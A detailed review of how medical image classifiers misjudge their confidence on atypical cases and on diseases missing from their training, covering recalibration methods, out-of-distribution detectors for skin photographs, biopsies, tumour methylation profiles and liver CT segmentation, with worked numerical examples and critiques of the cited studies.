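The main experiment divides the test cases into equal-sized groups by atypicality and measures accuracy and calibration in each. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Predictions are grouped into bins by confidence, and the ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size. If a model makes 100 predictions with 90 per cent confidence and gets 80 right, and makes another 100 with 60 per cent confidence and gets 60 right, the gaps are 10 points and zero,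 so the ECE is 5 points.

The balanced tests used data with roughly equal numbers of training examples per class. Class atypicality hardly varies in such data, so these tests isolate the effect of unusual inputs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested ResNets on ImageNet and on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, and RoBERTa, a language model, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The models were less accurate and worse calibrated on more atypical inputs, and they erred towards overconfidence.

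The imbalanced tests used "long-tailed" datasets, in which a few classes have many training examples and most have few. In ImageNet-LT, for example, the most common class has 1,280 training images and the rarest has five. In these tests, both kinds of atypicality were associated with lower accuracy and more overconfidence. Long-tailed datasets are closer than balanced ones to medical practice, where a skin clinic sees eczema every day and some tumours once in a decade.

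Lower accuracy on unusual cases would do little harm if the model's confidence fell to match. In *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023) tested whether it does in 504 published ImageNet models. They measured each image's average distance in the embedding to its ten nearest neighbours, split the images into five equal groups by that distance, and compared the least isolated group with the most isolated. They matched each image drawn from one group with an image of similar confidence from the other. If confidence already reflected rarity, the models would have been equally accurate on the two matched groups.

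At the same confidence, most models were less accurate on the isolated images. The difference was statistically significant in over 80 per cent of the models, and in 72 per cent after correcting for multiple tests. The pattern is widespread, but it may be small, because each side of the comparison had up to 20,000 images, enough for a gap of less than one percentage point to count as significant. The models were also tested on the same images, so the 504 results are far from independent.

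Xiong and colleagues identified overfitting as a likely cause, meaning that the network learns details of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones. Accuracy on the isolated images was 31.67 percentage points lower in the validation set than in the training set, compared with 0.6 points for images in crowded regions. When a network classifies nearly all its rare training examples correctly, training does little to lower its confidence on them.

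An overall ECE can hide the problem because errors on typical and unusual cases can cancel out, as in the earlier example of a 20 per cent risk that was right only on average. Xiong and colleagues therefore also measure the gap between confidence and accuracy separately at each level of rarity. Temperature scaling, the most common correction for overconfidence, left most of the difference in this gap between typical and unusual images.

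### Why a correct model can still be overconfident

Yuksekgonul and colleagues prove that overconfidence grows with atypicality in a simple model. They assume that each case has d independent features, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the true probability of a positive outcome is a logistic function:

P(Y = 1 | x) = σ(β*ᵀx), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

An ordinary logistic regression learns an estimate of β*, the true coefficients, from n cases. The proof assumes that the true effects are small (the length of β* is below some constant) and that n is large, with a fixed ratio of features to cases. Atypicality here is ‖x‖²/2, half the squared distance from the average case. When the model predicts a positive outcome with confidence u, its overconfidence is

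u − P(Y = 1 | P̂(X) = u)

where P̂(X) is the model's predicted probability. The theorem sorts cases into equal groups by atypicality and states that average overconfidence is never negative and increases from each group to the next.

The model has the right form, so the overconfidence comes from estimation. With many features and limited data, logistic regression tends to exaggerate the coefficients. Suppose the estimated coefficients are 1.5 times their true size. For a fairly typical patient with true log-odds of 0.2, the model estimates 0.3, so it predicts 57 per cent when the true probability is 55. For a patient whose features are all twice as far from average, the true log-odds are 0.4 and the model estimates 0.6, so it predicts 65 per cent when the true probability is 60, which is roughly double the error.

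This does not continue indefinitely, because there is little room for overconfidence when the true probability is already close to certainty. For example, if the true log-odds were 4 and the model gave 6, the probabilities would be 98.2 and 99.8 per cent, a gap of under two points. Under the assumption of small effects, most cases do not have probabilities this extreme.

The theorem gives the direction of the effect but little information about its size. With 100 features, 95 per cent of patients lie between about 8.6 and 11.4 standard deviations from the centre, so "typical" and "atypical" patients are at similar distances from the centre in this model. The theorem also assumes that the logistic formula holds everywhere, so it does not cover what may be the most dangerous case in medicine, an unusual patient to whom the learned relationship does not apply at all. The Bactrim patient's lungs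 failed without the signs that usually accompany lung failure, so a better estimate of the usual coefficients would not have helped her.

### Correcting the confidence of two patients

Temperature scaling divides a model's log-probabilities by one number, the temperature, and rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. A temperature above 1 makes every prediction less confident. Atypicality-aware recalibration lets the correction depend on the input, and adds a score for each class:

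log P_new(y | x) = φ(a_X(x)) · log P̂(y | x) + S_y + constant

φ(a) = c₀ + c₁a + c₂a²

P̂ is the model's original probability, φ is a multiplier that depends on atypicality, and S_y raises or lowers the probability of class y for every patient. The constant makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With fixed φ and no class scores, the method reduces to temperature scaling.

Setting up the adjustment requires a second set of cases with known answers, which the model did not train on. The hospital computes each case's original probabilities and atypicality, then searches for the three coefficients and the class scores that make the adjusted probabilities best fit the known answers. The network does not change. When a new patient arrives, the program computes the patient's atypicality, uses it to find the multiplier, and adjusts the probabilities.

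Suppose a model calls two patients' moles benign, each with 90 per cent confidence, and atypicality is 2 for the first and 12 for the second. The fitted multiplier is φ(a) = 1.1 − 0.05a, where a is atypicality, and all class scores are zero. The multiplier is 1 for the first patient, so the confidence stays at 90 per cent. For the second it is 0.5, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into their square root, 3 to 1, and lowers the confidence to 75 per cent. A clinic that refers patients whenever the chance of error exceeds 10 per cent would now refer only the second.

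Suppose the patients given 90 per cent confidence were split evenly between the two types, and these corrected figures were right. Temperature scaling would then give all of them 82.5 per cent, which is correct on average but wrong for both groups.

A positive multiplier alone never changes which answer is most likely, because it scales all the log-probabilities by the same factor, but class scores can. Suppose the model now gives both patients a 70 per cent chance of a benign mole, and the malignant class has a score of 0.5. The typical patient's chance of a benign mole falls to 59 per cent, so the answer stays the same. The atypical patient's chance falls to 48 per cent, which changes the answer to "malignant", because the class score has more effect when the original evidence gets less weight.

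In the experiments, recalibration with atypicality gave better-calibrated predictions than temperature scaling. It also raised accuracy on long-tailed data, in which some classes have far fewer training images than others. The accuracy gain may not carry over to hospitals. The standard test sets for these data include every class equally often, so a network trained on the unequal data predicts rare classes too seldom, and raising their scores corrects this. But a disease that is rare in the training records will usually be rare in the clinic too, and raising its score by the same amount there would produce many false diagnoses. A hospital would need to fit the recalibration to a sample of patients in which each disease is as common as it is in the clinic.

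### The skin-tone experiment

Skin classifiers often perform differently on lighter and darker skin. One remedy is to calibrate the model separately for each skin-tone group, but this requires knowing every patient's group, which clinics often don't record. Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked whether using atypicality could give the same benefit without skin-tone labels.

The researchers used Fitzpatrick17k, a public collection of clinical photographs labelled by skin tone on a six-point scale from lightest to darkest. A ResNet pretrained on ImageNet sorted the photographs into nine broad classes, such as inflammatory conditions and malignant melanoma. They then compared three corrections: one temperature for everyone, a separate temperature for each skin-tone group, and atypicality-aware recalibration, which did not use the skin-tone labels.

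The atypicality method improved both accuracy and calibration across the skin-tone groups, including the group with the worst performance. Using a separate temperature for each group gave almost the same results as using a single one, so differences between patients within a group probably mattered more than differences in how much caution each group needed.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from atypicality, because the new method also uses class scores, which can change the model's answers and so raise accuracy. Neither form of temperature scaling can do this. One could isolate the effect of atypicality by comparing the method with a version that keeps the class scores but uses the same multiplier for everyone.

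Accuracy is also a weak measure here, because a program that labelled every photograph "inflammatory" would be right on 66 per cent of the collection. A model could raise its accuracy by recognising more rashes while missing more melanomas. The mix of diseases may also differ between skin-tone groups, so a group's better score may partly reflect its mix of diseases.

The experiment shows that a correction can help patients with darker skin even when the program isn't given patients' skin tone. It does not show that the groups end up equal. If accuracy rose from 60 to 65 per cent in one group and from 70 to 76 in another, both would benefit but the gap would grow. Hospitals would still need skin-tone labels for some patients to check that the method works.

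Darker skin may not score as atypical in a given network either. If the embedding does not separate skin tones, a photograph of a disease on dark skin may sit close to photographs of other diseases on light skin, and the rarity score will be low just where the model is wrong. If it does, patients with darker skin will get less confident answers more often. That is appropriate when the answers are less reliable, but it could also mean more referrals and longer waits.

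Xiong and colleagues give an invented case in which a dark-skinned patient has a 40 per cent risk of skin cancer and a model is 98 per cent confident that there is none. Recalibration could bring that confidence down towards 60 per cent, which might be enough to prompt a biopsy. But lower confidence doesn't teach the model what cancer looks like on dark skin. For that it needs more photographs. (The nine classes were the same in training and testing, so the experiment also leaves open whether the score would detect a skin condition missing from training.)

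### From groups to individual errors

Even when accuracy clearly falls as atypicality rises, atypicality can be a poor way to flag individual errors. Suppose a clinic sorts 10,000 cases into five equal groups by atypicality, and the model's accuracy is 95, 93, 90, 85 and 75 per cent, from the most typical group to the least. The model makes 1,240 errors, of which 500 are in the most atypical group. If the clinic refers that whole group to a doctor, it catches about 40 per cent of the errors, but the model was right on three in four of the referred cases.

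Used to detect failures, this score would have an AUROC of about 0.68 (counting cases in the same group as ties). The model's own confidence might do better. The two are most useful together, as in the recalibration method, but neither will flag a confident wrong answer on a case that looks typical.

The density estimate can also rank patients wrongly. "Inflammatory" is a single class that covers many skin diseases, so its average may lie in a gap between acne and psoriasis. A strange photograph in that gap would get a low atypicality score, like the forty-five-year-old patient between the newborns and the ninety-year-olds.

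Sharing one covariance matrix between classes causes a different error, because the largest classes dominate it. Suppose, in one dimension, that inflammatory conditions make up 95 per cent of the images and have a standard deviation of 3, while melanomas make up the rest and have a standard deviation of 1. The shared standard deviation is about 2.9. A lesion four units from the average melanoma is then only 1.4 shared standard deviations away, so it looks ordinary, although it is four standard deviations away when measured against melanomas alone. The shared estimate is least suited to small classes, where a warning would be most valuable. Giving each class its own matrix would solve this in principle, but there are usually too few images of a rare disease to estimate one.

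### Later tests on medical images

The models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues ran a broader test of a closely related method, Density-Aware Calibration, in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025). The method adjusts the temperature for each image according to how far the image is from its nearest neighbours at several layers of the network. The team trained 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical, and tested them on images from a changed setting, such as a new scanner or a different tissue-staining method.

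In networks trained from scratch, the distance-based correction substantially improved calibration for breast density on mammograms from a different scanner. It had little effect on chest X-rays. On microscope slides with different staining, it made calibration worse when combined with two of the other correction methods. These results don't refute the 2023 findings, because the method was different and the tests changed the source of the images instead of sorting images from one source by rarity. But they mean that a hospital can't assume a distance score will improve its model's calibration.

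A much cruder remedy was more dependable. Roschewitz and colleagues added non-medical photographs of textures to the images used for calibration, equal in number to about a tenth of that set. With these extra images, ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well under changed conditions as a method designed for the purpose. However, calibration on familiar images often got worse, as one would expect if the textures mainly made the correction lower confidence on every image. When the researchers combined several models, adding the textures often did harm.

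Adapting newer networks called foundation models, which are large and trained in advance on broad collections of images, helped more. The adapted models were better calibrated under changed conditions whichever correction the researchers used. Corrections such as temperature scaling with the texture images still improved these models, so some miscalibration had remained.

*Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) argues that forcing a network to match the labels of atypical images exactly contributes to overconfidence, so it accounts for typicality during training. *Enhancing Healthcare LLM Trust with Atypical Presentations Recalibration* (2024) has medical language models rate atypicality themselves.

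Better networks do not necessarily give better distances. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) used embeddings to classify each tissue image by the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. It then examined the neighbours that led to wrong answers for breast and colon cancers, with images from five medical centres for each cancer. By chance, one in five of those neighbours would have come from the same centre as the image. With Phikon-v2, one of the models tested, the share was so high that the classifier was in effect matching images by hospital instead of by cancer. A rarity score built on such an embedding could miss an unusual tumour because its slide came from a familiar laboratory, or flag an ordinary tumour because its slide came from a new laboratory.

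## Diseases absent from training: skin photographs, biopsies and tumour profiles

The skin classifier in the atypicality experiments sorted photographs into nine classes, and every test photograph belonged to one of them. Clinics also face semantic shift, in which some patients have a disease that is not on the model's list, so any diagnosis it gives them will be wrong. Vanderbilt Health gives the example of a network trained to tell African mammals apart, which may confidently label a picture of a South American jaguar as a leopard.

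### Why a fixed list causes confident mistakes

A classifier's probabilities add up to 1 across the diagnoses on its list, so they reflect only how well each diagnosis fits relative to the others. Suppose the list contains only eczema and psoriasis, which are equally common, and a photograph shows a third disease that fits both badly. If the photograph's density is 0.0009 under eczema and 0.0001 under psoriasis, the probability of eczema is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.0001), or 90 per cent. A photograph with densities of 0.9 and 0.1 would also get 90 per cent, because the division hides how low both densities are, which is the only sign in this example that the patient has neither disease.

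*AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier research in which Dolezal and colleagues built a classifier for two types of lung cancer and designed it to estimate its own uncertainty. When they gave it slides of other cancers, it assigned 21.5 per cent of them to one of the two lung types with high confidence.

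Diseases missing from a model's training data are each rare, but together they account for a substantial share of patients. *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy and Ren, 2022) reports that hundreds of rare conditions together made up about 20 per cent of cases in one dermatology study. A model limited to the common conditions could correctly classify at most about 80 per cent of such patients. If it were correct in 90 per cent of the common cases, its overall accuracy would be about 72 per cent. Developers can't easily solve this by adding the missing diseases, because many have only a handful of recorded cases.

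### Google's skin classifier

In an early attempt at the problem, Roy, Ren and colleagues at Google (2021) used 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii for *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* Each case had up to six photographs that medical assistants took with ordinary digital cameras. The 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each formed the list. The other 199 conditions had 3,130 cases between them, an average of about 16 each.

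The researchers used 68 of the rare conditions for training, 66 for choosing the settings and 65 for the final test. No rare condition appeared in more than one group, so the test measured whether learning about some rare conditions helps a model recognise others. The test set contained 1,192 cases of listed conditions and 937 of unlisted ones.

The method, hierarchical outlier detection, gives the network 94 possible answers, one for each of the 26 listed conditions and 68 rare training conditions. The rarity score is the total probability of the 68 rare answers. Suppose a new patient has a blistering disease that was in neither group. The network might give eczema 25 per cent, the other listed conditions 15 per cent in total, and the rare conditions 60 per cent in total, with no single rare condition above 5 per cent. Eczema is the most likely single answer, but the rarity score is 0.60,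 so the system could withhold the diagnosis.

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

L = −log p(c | x) − λ · log p(g | x)

Here x is the set of photographs, c is the correct condition, and g is the group it belongs to, either listed or rare. The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of its conditions. If the network confuses one rare condition with another, the first part of the loss is high but the second stays low. The second part therefore trains the network to assign probability to the rare group as a whole, as it must for a disease absent from its training data.

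The weight λ has to be small, and the best value was 0.1. At λ = 1, the network diagnosed 50.5 per cent of the listed cases correctly, compared with 74.0 per cent at 0.1, and it was worse at finding unlisted cases than a network trained without any rare conditions.

The table shows how well each method separated unlisted from listed cases. The last column is the share of listed cases flagged at a cut-off that catches 95 per cent of the unlisted ones. This assumes that unlisted cases count as positive, which is the natural reading, though the paper does not state it.

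| Method | Trained on rare conditions? | AUROC | Listed cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | No | 0.721 | 81% |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.681 | 90% |
| One extra class for all rare conditions | Yes | 0.756 | 72% |
| A class for each rare condition | Yes | 0.783 | 73% |
| Hierarchical outlier detection | Yes | 0.794 | 66% |
| Five hierarchical models combined | Yes | 0.830 | 61% |

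Each step helped, but even the best result would be hard to use. If 200 of a clinic's 1,000 patients had unlisted conditions, the combined model would flag 190 of them and about 490 of the other 800. Only about 320 patients would get a diagnosis from the system.

Mahalanobis distance did worst, although it had been among the best scores for intensive-care patients from another hospital. Roy and colleagues suggest that some listed conditions had too few cases to estimate a covariance matrix for a 512-number embedding. Unlisted skin diseases are also "near" cases in the intensive-care benchmark's terms, because the clinics and cameras are the same and only the disease differs.

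The researchers also estimated how serious the mistakes would be, using penalty points. A wrong diagnosis scored 1 point, whether or not the patient's condition was on the list. Withholding a diagnosis from a patient with a listed condition scored 0.5 points, and every other outcome scored 0 points. The combined model had a lower penalty than an older Google-style baseline at every cut-off, and its penalty was lowest at the cut-off that caught 92 per cent of unlisted cases.

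That cut-off is probably wrong for a clinic. Let q be the chance that a patient's condition is unlisted, and assume that the model is always right about listed ones. Answering then has an expected penalty of q and abstaining has one of 0.5 × (1 − q), so abstaining is better when q is above one third. But 44 per cent of the test cases were unlisted, more than twice the share in the full collection. On those test cases, never answering would have incurred less than half the penalty of always answering. A photograph with a one-in-three chance of showing an unlisted condition in the test would have only a 14 per cent chance in a clinic where 20 per cent of patients have unlisted conditions, so the system should answer there.

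The penalties are also crude because calling a melanoma harmless carries the same penalty as confusing two mild rashes. Roy and colleagues describe the penalties as rough approximations checked by a dermatologist. In a separate analysis of risk, the combined model was best at finding conditions that can kill or permanently harm a patient if untreated, with an AUROC of 0.892, though that group had only 64 cases. For patients with the darkest skin the AUROC was 0.943, but this was based on only 18 unlisted and 28 listed cases.

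Both the combined model and the baseline gave some unlisted cases scores as low as those of ordinary listed cases. The method is likely to miss a rare rash that looks like eczema in a photograph, and learning to recognise 68 other rare conditions may do little to help.

### Biopsies of the stomach and colon

Dippel and colleagues got much better results with biopsies, small tissue samples that a pathologist examines under a microscope. At the Charité hospital in Berlin, the ten most common findings in stomach and colon biopsies accounted for about 90 per cent of cases. The rest were spread over 56 diseases, including many cancers. The researchers wanted a detector that learns the common findings and flags everything else. The final version of the study appeared in *NEJM AI* in October 2024.

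"Uncommon" here means uncommon among biopsies. Of the 31 colon slides with cancer, 23 showed ordinary bowel cancer, one of the most common cancers in the world. A detector never trained on it would still need to flag it.

The Berlin data contained 961 stomach slides and 1,012 colon slides with common findings, such as normal tissue, chronic gastritis and small benign growths. For each organ, the data also included 100 slides of uncommon diseases, which the researchers used only for testing. They collected about a third of these from the hospital's archives, going back to 2000.

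The detector uses outlier exposure, a technique that requires a second collection of easily obtained images that differ from the common findings. The researchers used 2,901 slides from other organs, such as the prostate, kidney and liver. They cut every slide into small square patches and trained a network to distinguish common stomach patches from patches of other tissue, then did the same for the colon. The rarity score of a new patch is the network's estimated probability that it belongs to the other tissue. A patch of stomach cancer usually gets a high score, even though it doesn't come from another organ, because it doesn't look like the common stomach patches.

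The program scores a whole slide by averaging the highest 10 per cent of its patch scores. It can also colour the slide by patch score, so a pathologist can see which area caused the flag.

The slide scores separated uncommon from common findings with an AUROC of 0.950 in the stomach and 0.910 in the colon. The next table gives the share of common slides that the detector would wrongly flag at three cut-offs, calculated from the shares of slides that the study reports as safely cleared.

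| Uncommon slides caught | Common stomach slides flagged | Common colon slides flagged | Common colon slides flagged, leaving out two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64% | 96% | 78% |
| 99% | 48% | 95% | 51% |
| 95% | 27% | 62% | 15% |

Among 1,000 stomach biopsies, 100 of them uncommon, the 95 per cent cut-off would flag 95 uncommon slides and about 244 common ones, so about 28 per cent of the flags would be correct. Unlisted conditions were twice as common in the skin example, but the share of correct flags was the same because the biopsy detector wrongly flags a much smaller share of common cases. For colon biopsies, the 95 per cent cut-off would flag about 650 of 1,000 slides.

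### What the biopsy detector missed

The last column leaves out two conditions that the detector failed to recognise: pseudomelanosis coli, a harmless brown discoloration of the colon's lining, and intestinal spirochaetosis, an infection in which bacteria form a thin fuzzy line along the lining's surface. They account for only six of the 100 uncommon colon slides, but removing them cuts the false-flag rate at the 95 per cent cut-off from 62 to 15 per cent, because that cut-off depends on the few hardest slides.

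Dippel and colleagues argue that pseudomelanosis doesn't matter clinically and that even experts usually need special stains to see spirochaetosis. They also list collagenous and lymphocytic colitis among the subtle changes that are hard to detect. These two forms of colitis are harder to dismiss because they cause chronic diarrhoea and are treatable.

Other diseases are hard to see in a single patch. A leiomyoma, a benign tumour of smooth muscle, can look the same as normal muscle up close, and a pathologist recognises it by its size and surroundings. Inflammation can change the arrangement of the colon's glands over an area larger than one patch.

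The averaging step could hide small lesions too. Suppose a slide has 1,000 patches and its score is the average of the 100 highest patch scores, which is 0.20 when the tissue is normal. If a tiny cancer fills five patches that score 0.95 each, the slide's score rises only to about 0.24. The coloured map would show the cancer clearly, but a pathologist might never open it if the slide's score were below the cut-off.

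Cancers had the highest AUROCs of any disease group in both organs. The detector gave high scores to carcinomas, lymphomas, sarcomas and melanomas that had spread from elsewhere, though it had trained on none of them as stomach or colon findings. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) capable of identifying uncommon gastrointestinal pathologies*, a summary for doctors, rates the evidence as "good". Dippel and colleagues expect the detector to find any cancer in these organs reliably, including types they didn't test. This is a reasonable hope, but the study hasn't shown it, because the 60 stomach cancers covered 19 types and nine of those had only one slide each.

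The researchers also tested the detector in Munich, on 349 slides from a different scanner, without retraining it. The AUROC was 0.945 for the stomach and 0.859 for the colon. They had excluded slides with tears typical of the Munich laboratory and matched the severity of inflammation to the Berlin slides, so the detector might do worse in a hospital that used it on unselected slides. Averaging the scores of ten randomly cropped and recoloured copies of each patch raised the stomach AUROC in Munich from 0.876 to 0.931, but made almost no difference in Berlin.

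### Could the detector clear slides on its own?

Frederick Klauschen, who helped supervise the study, estimates in LMU's *AI in medicine* that AI could diagnose a quarter to a third of cases automatically. The upper figure is close to the stomach result, where a cut-off that caught every uncommon slide cleared 36 per cent of the common ones. For the colon, a cut-off that caught every uncommon slide cleared only 4 per cent of the common ones, or 22 per cent when the two missed conditions were excluded.

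The paper describes this as automatic diagnosis without the risk of missing a less frequent disease, which is too strong. The detector caught all 100 uncommon slides, but the researchers had chosen its cut-off by looking at those same slides. Even with a cut-off fixed in advance, a detector that misses 2 per cent of uncommon slides would catch all 100 about 13 per cent of the time. In a hospital, that detector would miss about 200 of every 10,000 uncommon slides.

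The detector also doesn't diagnose anything. A slide it clears could be normal or show a bacterial infection of the stomach, a common finding that needs treatment. A second model would have to tell these apart, and its mistakes would add to the detector's.

### Training with and without unusual examples

For skin photographs, the AUROC rose as training included more rare conditions, from 0.721 with none to 0.731 with 17, 0.774 with 34, 0.787 with 51 and 0.794 with all 68. Roy and colleagues see no plateau and expect more conditions to help further, but the last two increases were much smaller than the one from 17 to 34 conditions.

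For biopsies, results depended heavily on which images the network learned to distinguish from common findings. This table shows the slide AUROC when Dippel and colleagues changed those images.

| Images used as outliers | Colon | Stomach |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.522 | 0.752 |
| Slides from a public cancer collection | 0.827 | 0.888 |
| Kidney slides from the same hospital | 0.868 | 0.883 |
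| Small-intestine slides from the same hospital | 0.917 | 0.924 |
| All the hospital's other tissues | 0.915 | 0.944 |

Everyday photographs were almost useless because the network could easily distinguish them from tissue without learning in detail what common colon tissue looks like. Slides from other hospitals probably allowed a similar shortcut through differences in staining. Small-intestine slides look so much like colon slides that the network had to learn finer features to tell them apart.

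A good embedding did nearly as well without using outlier examples. Scoring patches by nearest-neighbour distance in the embedding of CTransPath, a network trained on pathology slides, gave an AUROC of 0.950 for the stomach and 0.898 for the colon. A network trained on everyday photographs gave 0.739 and 0.664, and an autoencoder did no better. The distance score used no uncommon slides for comparison, but CTransPath had already been trained on more than 32,000 slides covering 32 types of cancer.

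A study of retinal photographs shows what a method without outliers can cost. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification*, trained an evidential network on nine conditions, including a normal retina. Networks of this kind usually output an amount of evidence for each condition, and the uncertainty is

u = K / (K + E)

where K is the number of conditions and E is the total evidence. With nine conditions and no evidence for any of them, u is 1. If the evidence adds up to 91, u falls to 0.09. Unlike ordinary probabilities, the total can therefore be low for every condition at once.

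The network flagged 87 per cent of 1,380 images of unlisted retinal diseases, and 82 per cent of 502 such images in a second collection. It also flagged 10 per cent of new images of listed diseases from the source of its training images, 23 per cent from another source, and 48 per cent of a set in which the disease was early or hard to identify.

In the difficult set, the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false diagnoses, rose from 77 to 92 per cent once Wang and colleagues removed the flagged images. The network was worse on the images it flagged, so flagging helped catch its errors as well as unlisted diseases. But ophthalmologists would have had to read almost half of the images themselves.

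### TRUECAM: lung-cancer slides and error targets

TRUECAM adds checks to an existing pathology model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) first described it in a preprint, *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, and *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the study in June 2026. They tested it mainly on identifying the subtype of non-small cell lung cancer from whole-slide images, the kind of task on which Dolezal's classifier confidently mislabelled other cancers. PolyU (2026), the Hong Kong university where the project's leader works, presents TRUECAM as a response to the lack of verifiable safeguards in existing pathology models.

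According to the laboratory magazine CLP, TRUECAM detects slides outside the model's scope, removes ambiguous regions from the image, and uses conformal prediction to keep the error rate within a chosen limit. It flags a case for a pathologist to review if the slide is out of scope or the uncertainty is high. Developers can add it to models of different designs and sizes.

Removing regions makes sense because much of a slide may be normal tissue, which doesn't help identify the type of cancer. But it could be risky for an unlisted disease, because the filter might discard unfamiliar tissue as ambiguous before the scope check, leaving only the ordinary parts of the slide to be checked.

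The conformal error limit holds for slides from the same source as the calibration cases. A slide of kidney cancer isn't from that source, and both lung subtypes are wrong for it, so the limit depends on the scope check removing such slides first. A tumour that closely resembles one of the two subtypes could pass the check and receive a confident wrong label.

Even for lung cancers, the answers pathologists are most likely to rely on can have an error rate above the set limit. In the standard method, the system may name one subtype or both, and it makes an error only if it leaves out the right one. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent and the system names both subtypes for 400 of 1,000 slides. Those 400 answers can't be wrong, so all 50 permitted errors could fall among the 600 slides for which it names only one. The error rate for those 600 slides would then be 8.3 per cent.

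### Tumours identified by DNA methylation

Some tumours are hard to identify under a microscope, so laboratories also measure DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on the DNA that differs between tumour types. An array records the marks at hundreds of thousands of sites, and a classifier compares the pattern with those of known tumours. Hospitals already use such classifiers, which also have a fixed list of tumour types.

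Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, collected 33 tumours whose types were not among the labels of a classifier in clinical use. The classifier labelled 14 of them (42 per cent) with confidence above 0.9, the threshold for accepting a result, so the threshold is not enough protection. The researchers chose these tumours because the classifier failed on them, so the 42 per cent cannot be taken as the rate for all unlisted tumours.

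To build a detector, the team at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital trained one network on a collection of sarcomas (cancers of bone and soft tissue) with 65 classes, and another on a collection of brain tumours with 91. They took a 500-number embedding from each network and compared five rarity scores, none of which requires examples of tumours outside the listed classes.

The best score represents each class by the single direction along which its training embeddings mostly lie. A new tumour is unusual if its embedding doesn't point in the direction of any class. This requires only 500 numbers per class, which suits rare tumours. The sarcoma network had 832 training cases, about 13 per class. A covariance matrix estimated from 13 cases can describe variation in at most 12 directions out of 500, so a separate Mahalanobis distance for each class would be based on very little information.

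With the sarcoma network, the direction score separated brain tumours from new sarcomas with an AUROC of 0.976. At the cut-off that caught 95 per cent of brain tumours, it wrongly flagged 7 per cent of sarcomas. Nearest-neighbour distance was almost as good, with an AUROC of 0.974 and 8 per cent of sarcomas flagged. The test included 129 sarcomas, so the difference in false flags is about one tumour. Mahalanobis distance flagged 47 per cent of sarcomas, but the paper gives the AUROC for this method as 0.607 in the text and 0.910 in a table, so the comparison with it needs checking before anyone relies on it.

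Telling brain tumours from sarcomas is also a fairly easy test, and the two collections came from different versions of the array, so the score might have partly reflected differences in equipment. Six tumour types appear in both collections, which makes it possible to check this. Alom and colleagues report that the sarcoma network gave low scores to tumours of these types from the brain collection. Their scores were still somewhat higher than those of the training sarcomas, but so were the scores of new sarcomas from the original collection.

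The 33 clinical tumours are a more realistic test. Their median rarity score was about 0.82, compared with 0.31 for the training sarcomas. The AUROC was 0.973 for the 27 tumours measured on one array and 0.980 for the six measured on a newer one. A laboratory could respond to a flag by asking a specialist to review the tumour or by ordering other genetic tests.

The unlisted tumours that the detector failed to flag were closely related to listed ones and driven by similar genetic changes. Mistaking a tumour for a related one may be less harmful than mistaking it for an unrelated one, since tumours with the same genetic cause sometimes respond to the same drug. But the right treatment can also depend on where a tumour grows and how quickly it spreads, and the study did not follow the patients to see whether the wrong label would have changed their care.

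## Liver CT: checking flags against real segmentation failures

Before surgery or radiotherapy for a liver tumour, someone has to outline the liver on the patient's scan, a task called segmentation. A CT or MRI scan is a stack of cross-sections, and tracing the liver by hand on each one is slow, so many hospitals use a neural network that labels every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) as liver or not liver. Clinicians normally check the outline before they use it, but they may stop looking closely if the network is nearly always right. Flagging the few bad outlines would show them when to take more care.

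Researchers usually judge an outline by its Dice score, which measures its overlap with an outline drawn by an expert:

Dice = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here |A| and |B| are the volumes inside the two outlines, and |A ∩ B| is the volume they share. The score is 1 if the outlines match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. If the network leaves out a 60 ml piece of a 1,500 ml liver, the Dice score is 2 × 1,440 / (1,500 + 1,440), or 0.98.

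Researchers can treat the expert's outline as correct and test whether the flagged scans are the ones the network outlined badly, instead of labelling some patients as OOD in advance. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* that when a hospital starts using a network trained elsewhere, all its scans are technically OOD, but only some of the outlines may be bad.

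Models sometimes do outline unusual scans badly. Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cite an earlier liver model whose outlines were clinically acceptable on 96 per cent of test scans. It did poorly on one scan showing ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, and another showing a stent, a tube that holds a vessel or duct open. The training scans had included neither.

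### Distances in an embedding of nearly 100,000 numbers

Woodland and colleagues tested whether distance scores could find bad liver outlines produced by four models, three for MRI and one for CT. They took each scan's embedding from the middle of the network, where the representation is most compressed. They counted an outline as a failure if its Dice score was below 0.95, but lowered the limit to 0.80 for one model because only one of its outlines scored above 0.95.

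Mahalanobis distance requires the inverse of the covariance matrix. For the first MRI model, this inverse took about 2.6 hours to compute and 75.5 gigabytes to store. At eight bytes per entry, a matrix of that size implies that even the compressed embedding had nearly 100,000 numbers. The model had only 337 training scans, which can differ from their average in at most 336 directions, so the estimated variance is zero in every other direction.

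Mahalanobis distance divides by these variances, so the zeros make it impossible to calculate. In practice, rounding errors tend to turn the zeros into tiny numbers. If rounding gives one direction a variance of 0.000001, a difference of 1 from the average in that direction adds a million to a new scan's squared distance, whether or not the difference is meaningful.

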